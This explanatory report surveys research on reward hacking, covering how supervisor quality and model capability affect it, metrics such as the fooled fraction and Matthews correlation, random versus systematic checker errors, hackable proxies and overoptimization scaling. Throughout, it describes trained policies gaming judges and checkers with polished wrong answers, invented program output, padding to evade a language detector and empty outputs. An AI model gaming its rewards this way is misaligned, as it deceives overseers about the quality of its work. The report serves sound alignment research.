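# How reward hacking changes with the quality of the supervisor and the capability of the model, and how to measure it

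## The question and the terms it needs

Reward hacking means getting a high reward through errors in the reward signal, without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Any model that learns from approval can do it, because whoever gives the approval misses things. Similarly, a teacher marking homework in a hurry might look only at the layout and the last line of each page. Neat pages with a confident last line then earn full marks whether or not the sums are right, and over a term the pupil may improve at neat pages faster than at sums. This can happen without the pupil planning or even noticing it, because habits that earn marks persist while others die out.

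How much a model hacks its reward should depend on the quality of its supervisor and on its own capability. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt called for measurements of this in *Measuring and forecasting risks*, part of Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, in which the American funder offered grants of up to $1 million. Steinhardt imagined a model supervised by rushed workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Such a model might produce bad outputs that a more careful person would still catch easily. As models grow more powerful, their supervisors may have to grow more attentive, and the important question is by how much: "can a slightly more attentive supervisor steer a much more powerful model", or is a slight improvement in supervision enough only for a slightly more powerful one? If a slight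 improvement is enough for a much more powerful model, a modest rise in the supervision budget covers several generations of models. If it isn't, the cost of supervision rises with every generation, and eventually developers can't find more careful people to hire.

Reward hacking requires only inadequate feedback, though Steinhardt's description of models having an incentive to deceive can suggest that it also requires intent. Open Philanthropy's umbrella request classed reward hacking as a case of inadequate feedback, where people cannot judge complex behavior well enough to reward it properly. It separately listed the danger of a system that understands its evaluators and misleads them on purpose.

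### Why anecdotes were not enough

Examples of reward hacking were already plentiful in 2021, but Steinhardt wanted measurements, which he defined as any reproducible quantity, or set of quantities, associated with the phenomenon. A learning curve counts, but a single anecdote, a thought experiment or a theorem doesn't. He complained that researchers had not yet described many of the most important risks in terms of something they could observe and count. A single example of reward hacking proves that a supervisor can be fooled, but we can't tell from it whether more careful supervision would stop the hack or whether more capable models use it more.

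Steinhardt ranked knowledge of a risk in four levels. Researchers first find an example, then characterize the phenomenon systematically, then learn whether it grows or shrinks as models and data scale up, and finally describe that scaling in numbers. The question about attentive supervisors belongs to the fourth level, since "slightly" and "much" are amounts. Proposals also had to show that their measurements were sound, with controls and an account of the noise, and relevant to large deep learning systems. Null results were welcome. Another criterion was rich data, because a trend on a small, simple dataset may not hold on a richer one. This is a real concern for the evidence now available, much of which comes from small models doing school mathematics.

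Steinhardt suggested measuring the quality of the supervisor by time or pay. Both have units, and whoever sets the budget can vary them. Cheap and careful supervisors also probably differ a lot. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) recounts an earlier experiment on short stories in which Mechanical Turk workers showed no preference for human writing over a model's when they rated the two separately, while English teachers clearly preferred the human stories. A likely reason, reported in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, is that the crowd workers tended to judge a text's form more than its content.

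But teachers differ from crowd workers in training as well as in care, so the comparison doesn't isolate attention. Pay and logged time don't measure attention either, so it has to be checked separately. *STORIUM* (2020), a platform for evaluating machine-written stories, paid workers $0.50 per rating on the assumption that a rating took two minutes. Amazon's log showed an average of ten minutes, but the gaps between submissions showed that workers were accepting several tasks at once, waiting, and then submitting the answers in a burst. Most had not read the context they were rating against. None of this work trained a model against its raters, so it establishes a gap that training could exploit but doesn't show that training does exploit it.

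The same funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, returned to the subject in a 2025 request for research on "reward hacking of human oversight". Its only condition for eligibility was that the errors come from people, whose assessments had to differ in important ways from the best available labels. Showing that a learned scoring model could be hacked was not enough. The funder preferred projects in which models actually exploit these errors during training, ideally to the point where egregiously bad outputs still get high ratings. It also wanted to know how such models behave afterwards, when no reward is on offer. The request is narrower than Steinhardt's and doesn't ask for a scaling curve. Its eligibility rule would exclude much of the best recent data, because the supervisor in the 2026 experiments is usually another language model. Experiments without people can't show whether language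 models fail in the way hurried people do.

### The training loop

The *policy* is the model being trained, the *supervisor* is the person or system that scores its outputs, and the *reward* is the score. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the supervisor scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the experiments in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), the policy answered eight problems eight times each at every step, and the algorithm compared each answer with the other seven to the same problem. A run lasted 150 to 250 steps, so even these small experiments each needed about 10,000 to 16,000 scored answers.

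Few teachers would mark that many, and the usual way around it is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to predict them. Finally they train the policy against the reward model's scores. In the standard version, the reward model gives each answer a score r such that

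probability that a person prefers A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. The reward model is like an assistant who has studied a stack of the teacher's old marks and now does the marking alone. If the teacher had a weakness for neat pages, the assistant has probably picked it up, and may have added some of its own.

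*Reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF, replaces the people with a language model. Anthropic introduced the term in its work on Constitutional AI. This report calls a language model in that role a *judge*. In Wang's experiments the judge saw a problem and a proposed solution, without the reference answer, and had to answer Yes or No to "Is the final answer of this solution correct?" The more strongly it leaned toward Yes, the higher the reward. Much of the appeal of AI feedback is its lower price. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and an AI preference costs under a cent. Where the task allows it, developers can also use a program as the supervisor, such as tests for code or a checker for final answers. Programs are consistent but narrow. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang,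 Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker that reads only the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented working the same reward as a sound derivation.

Human and AI supervisors also err differently. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. This matters for reward hacking, which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes as learning to exploit systematic errors. A pupil can learn to exploit a teacher who never checks the final addition, even if the rest of the marking is reliable, but can learn nothing from a tired teacher's random slips. A consistent AI judge could therefore be easier to game than an erratic person, but relying on the rule of thumb here would be rash, because crowd workers who judge answers by their form are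 biased too.

### How anyone can tell

A teacher cannot tell from marks alone whether a pupil is learning arithmetic or learning to please the marker. That requires a *gold standard*, a trusted measure of true quality that is kept out of training. In a school, a head teacher could provide one by slowly re-marking a sample of the homework and never showing the pupil the result. Kenton and colleagues used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. Under a plain AI judge, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which they could detect only by checking against the known answers. They kept those answers out of training to imitate real tasks that lack them, since anyone who had such answers for a real task would train on them.

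Researchers can also stipulate a gold standard. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated one large reward model as the truth, had it label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on those labels to act as the fallible supervisor. The labels were cheap enough to trace whole curves, but none came from people. Even where real answers exist, the gold standard can be wrong. Wang checked 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the gold standard had marked wrong, all from runs in which the policy's formatting had drifted. In 17 of them, the program that reads off the final number had made an error.

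A supervisor makes mistakes before training starts, and those are not yet hacking. A hurried teacher might pass two of every ten wrong sums in the first week out of carelessness. If that rises to eight in ten by the end of term, the pupil has found how to get wrong answers past the teacher. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) therefore counts only the rise above the judge's initial errors, and Wang does the same with the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts.

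The remaining term measures how far training has moved the policy. The *KL distance* (for Kullback–Leibler) compares the probabilities that the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀ give to the same outputs y:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over outputs y drawn from π, of ln[π(y) / π₀(y)].

KL divergence is measured here in nats. A model that used to open an answer in eight different ways, equally often, and now always uses one of them has moved ln 8, or about 2.1 nats. In RLHF, developers commonly subtract a multiple of this distance from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point. KL has limits as a measure, however. Gao and colleagues found that it gives clean trends within one training method, but that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A policy can also drift a long way in directions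 unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior a great deal.

### Four factors in one question

Steinhardt's question involves four quantities that are easy to confuse. Supervisor *skill* is what the supervisor could catch with ample time, and *effort* is how much time, money or computation goes into catching it. A mathematician with thirty seconds per page and a novice with an hour may miss the same number of wrong sums, but more time would help only the mathematician, who knows what to look for. *Capability* is how good the policy is at the task, and *optimization pressure* is how hard training has pushed it toward reward. A policy can be capable at the start of this training, before it has been under much optimization pressure. Steinhardt's phrase "more expressive and heavily optimized" covers both capability and optimization pressure.

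It is useful to separate these factors because they have different remedies. A school can pay for more hours of marking, but it may need to find other teachers to get more skilled marking. Developers can reduce optimization pressure by stopping training early, if they know when to stop, but reducing capability would mean giving up what they paid for. In experiments, the factors tend to change together. The judge that Kenton and colleagues used solved 66.7% of the held-out problems when asked to solve them itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so late in the run it had been under more optimization pressure and had also become more capable. Either change could contribute to a rise in hacking.

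With the factors separated, the question takes a more exact form. Let H be the amount of hacking, s the supervisor's skill and c the policy's capability, and hold effort and pressure fixed. If the supervisor improves a little, the rise in capability that leaves H unchanged is

Δc / Δs ≈ −(∂H/∂s) / (∂H/∂c).

The *returns to better supervision* is the hacking that a better supervisor removes divided by the hacking that a more capable policy adds. Replacing s with effort gives the returns to working harder. The definition assumes that hacking rises with capability, which is an empirical claim and far from certain. The ratio also depends on units. A supervisor who is 10% more accurate may support a policy with twice the parameters and only slightly better test scores, and whether that policy counts as "much more powerful" depends on which of the two is used to measure capability.

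### Weak compared with what

"Weak supervisor" has two meanings, and the literature switches between them. A supervisor can be weak in absolute terms, because it makes many exploitable errors on the task, or weak relative to the policy, because the policy is better at the task. In one of Wang's examples, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge accepted the answer, although it had nearly five times as many parameters as the policy and was the strongest judge in the main experiment. It was therefore strong relative to the policy but still made an exploitable error. By contrast, the judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues could solve two thirds of a set of competition-style problems, and was weak only because the policy had become better than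 it was.

Wang calls the two hypotheses the gap account and the judge account. In the gap account, the difference in capability between judge and policy determines how fast and how far hacking goes. In the judge account, the judge's own quality determines this. Comparing a weak judge with a strong one on the same policy can't separate the accounts, because changing the judge also changes the gap. Separating them requires a crossed design, in which different judges face policies of different ability, so that some pairs have similar gaps but different judges. The distinction matters for planning supervision because, if the gap account is right, a supervisor who was good enough last year can be too weak for this year's model, and the problem returns with every new model. Under the judge account, reducing the judge's errors remains useful when the next model arrives.

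## How a supervisor's errors turn into rewards for wrong answers

Suppose a policy answers 100 mathematics problems and gets 30 right. The supervisor accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, which comes to 24 right answers and 14 wrong ones. Of the 38 answers that earn a reward, 37% are wrong. If a is the policy's accuracy, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of right answers that the supervisor accepts, and FPR is the false positive rate, then

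wrong share of accepted answers = (1 − a) × FPR / [(1 − a) × FPR + a × TPR].

A more careful supervisor with a false positive rate of 5% would accept 3.5 wrong answers on average, and 13% of the accepted answers would be wrong. In both cases, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is higher than the false positive rate because the policy writes more wrong answers than right ones. This share rises on harder problems. If the policy got only 10 in 100 right, the supervisor with the 20% false positive rate would accept 8 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so more than two thirds of the rewards would go to wrong answers before any hacking began.

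### Why the error rate rises during training

A false positive rate is an average over the kinds of wrong answer the policy writes. In the example, suppose 56 of the 70 wrong answers are messy and 14 are polished, and the supervisor accepts 5% of the messy ones and 80% of the polished ones. It then accepts 2.8 + 11.2 = 14 wrong answers, which gives the 20% rate.

Polished answers earn rewards more often than messy ones, so training makes them more common, and the supervisor then sees more of the answers it judges badly. If all 70 wrong answers end up polished, the supervisor would accept 56 of them, a false positive rate of 80%, even though its standards hadn't changed. Approval would have risen from 38% to 80%, but accuracy would still be 30%, and 70% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

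Accuracy stays flat here because the example assumes that the policy can't solve any of the 70 problems. Every answer it samples for them is wrong, so it can earn rewards only through polish. If it could sometimes solve them, training would reinforce its right answers too, since the supervisor accepts 80% of those as well.

An audit before training would measure the 20% rate, which is correct for the starting mixture of answers but far too low for the later one. To predict the later rate, the auditor would need to know how the supervisor judges the answers the policy will move toward, and the sample may contain very few of them.

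*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports this rise in language models trained on judgments of their own answers to grade-school mathematics problems. To separate changes in the policy from changes in the judge, the study had a frozen copy of the original judge assess the policy's wrong answers before and after one round of training. The judge's false positive rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion model, and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion model, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. The judge with the lowest rate before training had the highest rate afterward, so initial error rates would have been a poor guide to choosing among these judges. When training instead rewarded exact matches with the known answer, the rise disappeared and accuracy improved by 3 points. The 4-billion-parameter model solved only about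 20% of the problems, probably because, as Wang points out, the set-up suppressed its reasoning.

The false positive rate can rise without hacking. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a judge that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Neither model had been trained against that judge, and the likely explanation is that stronger models make subtler mistakes. An improving policy could therefore raise the false positive rate just by making fewer obvious mistakes. A second training run with correct rewards helps separate this effect from hacking, because its policy also improves but isn't rewarded for exploiting the judge.

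The false positive rate can also stay the same during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used the original tests for a collection of short programming tasks as the supervisor, about three per task, and a set of about a hundred tests per task as the gold standard. The weak tests accepted the same wrong programs every time and inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. Yet false positives were no more common after 400 steps than at the start, and training on the weak tests lowered scores on new tasks by at most about three quarters of a point. Zhang examined the programs that passed the weak tests but failed the gold standard and found that about half were definitely wrong, so the errors were real. But they were scattered over many different programs, so the policy had no general trick to learn from them. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model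 might find a pattern that these missed.

### Measures of hacking and what they miss

The same example gives a value for each of the usual measures.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward (approval rate) | 38% | 80% |
| Gold score (accuracy) | 30% | 30% |
| Gap between reward and gold score | 8 points | 50 points |
| False positive rate | 20% | 80% |
| Fooled fraction | 0 | 0.75 |
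| AUC | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.57 | 0 |

The **gap between reward and gold score** is the easiest measure to compute, but wrongly rejected answers can cancel out wrongly accepted ones. A supervisor that rejects 6 of 30 right answers and accepts 6 of 70 wrong ones has a gap of zero, even though a fifth of the answers it accepts are wrong.

The **false positive rate** avoids this problem because it leaves out the rejected right answers. But it doesn't measure how many wrong answers the policy gives, so it can rise even as the supervisor accepts fewer of them. If the policy's accuracy rose to 90% while the false positive rate rose to 80%, the supervisor would accept 8 wrong answers per hundred, down from 14 at the start. If the supervisor gives scores instead of verdicts, the rate also requires a cutoff. Wang set the cutoff before training so that 80% of right answers passed,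 and kept it fixed.

The **fooled fraction** corrects for the errors that the supervisor was already making. If FPR₀ is the rate before training,

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀),

which is (0.80 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.75 in the example. A supervisor whose rate rose from 60% to 90% would also have a fooled fraction of 0.75, so h should always be reported together with the rates behind it.

**Onset** and **plateau** describe how h develops over a run. Wang defined onset as the first training step at which h reached 0.5 in two consecutive five-step windows, and plateau as the average of h over steps 101 to 150. Suppose the false positive rate in the example climbs steadily for 120 steps, passing 60% (where h is 0.5) at step 80, and then levels off with h at 0.75. With a threshold of 0.3, the onset would be step 48, and with a threshold of 0.8, there would be no onset. The choice of threshold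 mattered in Wang's data because h under the strongest judge settled just below 0.5. Four of the eight runs against that judge had no onset, although the typical run passed 0.3 before step 50. The plateau also depends on its window, and under one of the other judges h was still rising after step 150.

**AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the supervisor scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5. For a supervisor that only accepts or rejects, AUC equals (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2. Researchers can measure AUC before training and without choosing a cutoff, which makes it attractive for comparing supervisors. But it averages over all wrong answers, so rare errors barely affect it. If one wrong answer in a thousand is a blank page, a supervisor that gives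 blank pages full marks loses at most 0.001 of AUC, yet a policy that discovers this error can get full marks on every problem by submitting blank pages. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment of this kind in which 5 of 10 training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

The **Matthews correlation coefficient** is the ordinary correlation between the supervisor's verdicts and the truth when both are yes or no. With TP and FP for the numbers of right and wrong answers accepted, and FN and TN for the numbers of right and wrong answers rejected,

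MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Before training, the coefficient is (24 × 56 − 14 × 6) / √(38 × 30 × 70 × 62), or about 0.57. After training it is 0, because the supervisor accepts 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, so its verdict doesn't help tell them apart. Kenton and colleagues defined hacking as a fall in this coefficient over training. They chose it because it uses all four counts, reflects both wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, and is distorted less than accuracy when most answers are right or most are wrong. In their runs with an unaided judge, it fell steadily while the reward rose.

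The coefficient still depends somewhat on how often the policy is right. If accuracy rose from 30% to 90% and the supervisor's two rates stayed at 80% and 20%, the coefficient would fall from 0.57 to 0.41 even if the policy exploited no new errors. This probably doesn't explain the decline that Kenton and colleagues saw, because their policy's accuracy fell after an early peak.

All of these measures require a gold standard, and most change as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend that researchers report both error rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training. Most published error rates come from a fixed set of outputs.

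### Random and systematic errors

A supervisor's errors are *random* if the chance of an error depends only on how correct the answer is. They are *systematic* if they depend on some other property of the answer that a policy can learn to produce, such as polish.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to training. A right answer earns a reward with probability TPR and a wrong one with probability FPR. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm in these experiments, subtracts the average reward of a group of answers to the same problem and divides by the standard deviation σ. Right answers are then ahead of wrong ones by J/σ on average, where J = TPR − FPR is known as Youden's index. If p is the share of wrong answers and η the learning rate, p changes at the rate

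dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

When J is positive, training eliminates wrong answers, and the supervisor's errors affect only how long this takes. When J is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers, and when it is negative, wrong answers replace right ones. In an experiment that trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with random errors added to the rewards, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the equation predicts.

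In the worked example, J is 0.6 before training, so the equation predicts success as long as the policy sometimes finds a right answer. This assumes that the error rates stay fixed. If polished wrong answers become more common, J falls to 0 and learning stops. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the rates can drift, in which case the equation gives only the direction of learning at that moment. A favorable J before training therefore doesn't guarantee success when the errors are systematic.

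Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two types of error. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums of long decimal numbers. With an error-free checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Adding random errors to the checker at rates of 20% or 50% delayed learning but mostly led to a similar final accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, its false positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing more to learn from and its accuracy stalled.

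Other faults made accuracy collapse. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell to 0.6% with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy had learned to write something that looked like a Python program and to invent its output. When the accepted word was "Certainly", accuracy held at 64%, because the policy opened with the word and then mostly reasoned as before. Egashira and colleagues found that the result depended on how common the rewarded habit was at the start and whether it tended to accompany right or wrong answers. Habits that accompanied wrong answers led to collapse if they were common, but faded before doing any harm if they were rare.

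The overall error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In one comparison, the first checker accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct value, and the second accepted them on one side only. The second made strictly fewer errors, but training with it produced worse policies, probably because they learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

The checker did less damage when it systematically rejected right answers. When it rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other padded its answers with repeated words until the language detector misclassified them. Both still learned the arithmetic, but later. A policy can usually learn to avoid triggering such errors and still learn the task, unless the checker rejects everything in some domain, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from in that domain.

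Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty checker with an error-free one every tenth step. This mostly fixed the stalled runs, but the collapsing runs needed the error-free checker every second step. In most cases the false positive rate still climbed to 100%, because the policy learned to combine the rewarded habit with correct reasoning. A false positive rate near 100% therefore means that the supervisor can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones, but the policy may still be doing the task well.

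Random errors can still do harm, although *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found, like Rad and colleagues, that they mainly affect the speed of learning. Gupta and Joshi report that in that study, flipping the verdicts on up to 15% of whole groups of answers lowered the policies' scores by less than 2 points, but flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered them by 3 to 4.7 points. They also cite a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that lost only 4 points when the rewards on 40% of questions were reversed, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that collapsed at 30%, where J was still 0.4. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so this tolerance may partly be specific to one model family.

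Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a similar theoretical result for reward models trained on human preferences in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They assumed that true quality follows a bell curve and that people choose the better of two answers only with some probability. This noise lowered a constant in their guarantee of how much quality training can gain, but didn't change the form of the law. The annotators in their model make random errors and share no bias, so the result doesn't cover raters who all prefer, for example, confident answers or good layout.

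### Whether more computation makes up for a worse supervisor

If random errors only slow learning, developers should be able to compensate for a worse supervisor by spending more on training. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested this on grade-school mathematics with Qwen models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers.) They took the correct verdict on each answer and flipped it at random, with probability p for right answers and x for wrong ones, and tried every combination from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. They varied computation through the number of answers r that the policy wrote to each problem, which was 8, 16 or 32. For the larger model, final accuracy roughly followed

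accuracy ≈ 0.508 + 0.0344 log₂ r + 0.565x + 0.577p − 0.936x² − 1.052p² − 1.978xp.

Each doubling of r, the number of answers, adds about 3.4 percentage points. Flipping 40% of verdicts in both directions lowers the result by about 18 points, so according to the curve, making up the loss would take more than five doublings, or about 36 times as many answers. That is far outside the range they tested, and they found that returns to computation diminish sharply. They concluded that computation and the quality of supervision are not interchangeable.

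The results in their appendix are more favorable to extra computation. When both error rates were 30%, the larger model did better with 64 answers per problem than with 4 answers and a perfect supervisor. Sampling 16 times as many answers made up for the supervisor's errors in this case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a better supervisor would cost.

The results don't refute Rad and colleagues' equation, which describes unlimited training with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Mitsuhashi and colleagues trained for a single pass through the data with such a penalty. They increased the number of answers per step rather than the number of steps, and their learning curves show that policies with noisier supervisors needed more steps.

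Their other main conclusion, that rejecting right answers does more harm than accepting wrong ones, has weaker support. The fitted curve peaks at a false positive rate of about 30%, with higher accuracy than under a perfect supervisor. But setting x to 0 and p to 0.3 in the same curve raises accuracy by nearly as much. With one run per setting, both increases could be noise or a result of fitting too simple a curve to the data. On programming tasks, Rad and colleagues found that accepting wrong answers did slightly more harm than rejecting right ones at the same J.

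Because the flips were random, the policies had no pattern to exploit, so the study measures the harm from noise rather than from hacking. With systematic errors, extra computation also gives the policy more chances to find the polished wrong answers. A developer who responds to a weak supervisor by training more could then end up with a worse policy.

### Hackable proxies

Theorists have asked whether an imperfect reward can be safe to optimize at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, start from two reward functions, the true one and a *proxy* that stands in for it, and a set of possible policies. The pair is *hackable* if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

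J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J here means the average reward that a policy collects. In other words, some change of policy improves the proxy score and makes the true result worse.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Leaving out the kitchen is harmless because it is worth no more to the owner than either of the rooms that the proxy includes.

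This safety disappears when the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic half the time and nothing else. Its proxy score and true score are both 0.5. If it instead cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen always, its proxy score drops to 0.4 while its true score rises to 1.4, so the two rewards rank the policies differently. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when the policies include all the ways of randomizing, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of how often each thing happens, and a policy can adjust those frequencies by any small amount. Unless the two sums rise in the same direction, some small adjustment increases one and decreases the other. But for a finite list of policies, useful unhackable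 proxies always exist.

The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Language models choose their words at random and training adjusts the probabilities in small amounts, so the pessimistic case is the relevant one. However, a reward counts as hackable if any harmful change exists, and training may never come across it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking. The definition also can't rank supervisors, because a hurried crowd worker and a careful expert both give hackable rewards, and Steinhardt's question is about the difference between them.

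*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later, more practical definition, which requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behavior of a starting policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that scores highest on it has a lower true reward than the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that it is less strict. The worked example isn't hacking by this definition, because the supervisor's verdicts initially correlate with the truth at 0.57 and training leaves accuracy at 30%, where it started. It is still hacking in the sense used here, since approval more than doubled through the supervisor's errors alone. A developer who cares only about whether training made the policy worse might prefer the 2024 definition, but it would miss a policy that learned only how to get approval.

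### Extreme errors and the KL penalty

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the supervisor's scores are more trustworthy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this protection can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the supervisor's error. The result depends on whether X is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

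If the supervisor's error is heavy-tailed, a policy can get an enormous reward while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point. Suppose the starting policy produces an error above t with probability 1/t³, and a new policy differs only in producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of its answers. Those errors average 1,500, so the average reward rises by about 15, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of about 0.15 nats. If the new policy instead produces errors above one million in one answer per 100,000, it gains the same 15 points with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. Rarer and more extreme hacks therefore require less divergence, and true quality hardly changes because nearly all the answers stay the same. With an exponential tail, where the probability is e^−t, either change would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

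Kwa and colleagues' reassuring result requires more assumptions than their worrying one. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Independence is a stronger condition than errors averaging zero at every level of quality. In their counterexample, errors meet that weaker condition but occur only on mediocre answers, so selecting for high reward ends up selecting mediocre answers whose errors happened to raise their reward.

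Kwa and colleagues also checked two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They searched for extreme inputs to the larger model, but a policy that used the best one in 1% of its answers would have gained less than 0.03 in reward for about 13 nats of KL divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out rarer and larger errors. Other researchers have found that policies do get worse when they are optimized hard against reward models, but heavy tails don't seem necessary to explain this. Kwa and colleagues suspect that it happens because the reward models' errors depend on the quality of the answer.

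The theorem also doesn't apply to a supervisor with a maximum score, such as a judge that answers Yes or No, because the error then can't exceed 1. A policy can still hack such a supervisor while staying a small KL distance from the starting policy. In the worked example, a fifth of the starting policy's wrong answers were polished. Making all of them polished moves the policy by ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, on the problems it can't solve, and doesn't move it on the rest. A KL penalty loose enough to allow useful learning could easily permit that. The theorem shows only that bad policies with a small KL distance exist. Whether training reaches them depends on how often the policy happens to produce answers that the supervisor wrongly rewards.

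## How overoptimization changes with the size of a reward model

A policy trained against an imperfect reward model usually improves at first. Past some point, its reward keeps rising but its true quality falls, which researchers call *overoptimization*. Developers would like to know in advance where that point lies and how far a better reward model would move it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published the first systematic measurements, using GPT-3-generation models. Much of the later work uses their experimental design.

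### A reward model in place of the human

Gao and colleagues used as their gold standard a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained earlier on human preferences. Using human raters instead would have been too expensive, because the effects are small and each point on a curve needs many ratings.

The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. This gave 100,000 comparisons. The researchers kept a tenth for testing and used the other 90,000 to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each one and had the gold model score the answers along the way. Because the gold model always gives the same answer the same score, they knew the true quality of every answer exactly.

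In the school example, the experiment measures how far a pupil can exploit an assistant's misunderstanding of the teacher, assuming that the teacher is never wrong. It includes nothing like the mistakes that Steinhardt's hurried worker makes before any reward model exists. Gao and colleagues call this omission their main limitation. They also warn that reward models may be too similar to one another. If the gold model and the reward models trained on its labels make the same mistakes, the measurements won't show them.

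One riddle from their appendix illustrates optimization against a weak reward model. They used a reward model with 12 million parameters to pick the highest-scoring of n answers to "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers it picked a sponge, with a true score of 0.48. From 100 it picked a tornado, which it scored much higher than the sponge, although the true score was −0.34. From 30,000 it picked a pothole, with a true score of 0.55. On a single question the true score jumps around like this as n grows, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

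### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured optimization pressure by d, the square root of the KL distance. They set the starting policy's average score to 0 and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. The average true score R then followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small amounts of training. The other formulas tested fitted or extrapolated worse.

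The best stopping point is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2βd, so

d* = α/2β and R* = α²/4β.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so

d* = exp(α/β − 1) and R* = βd*.

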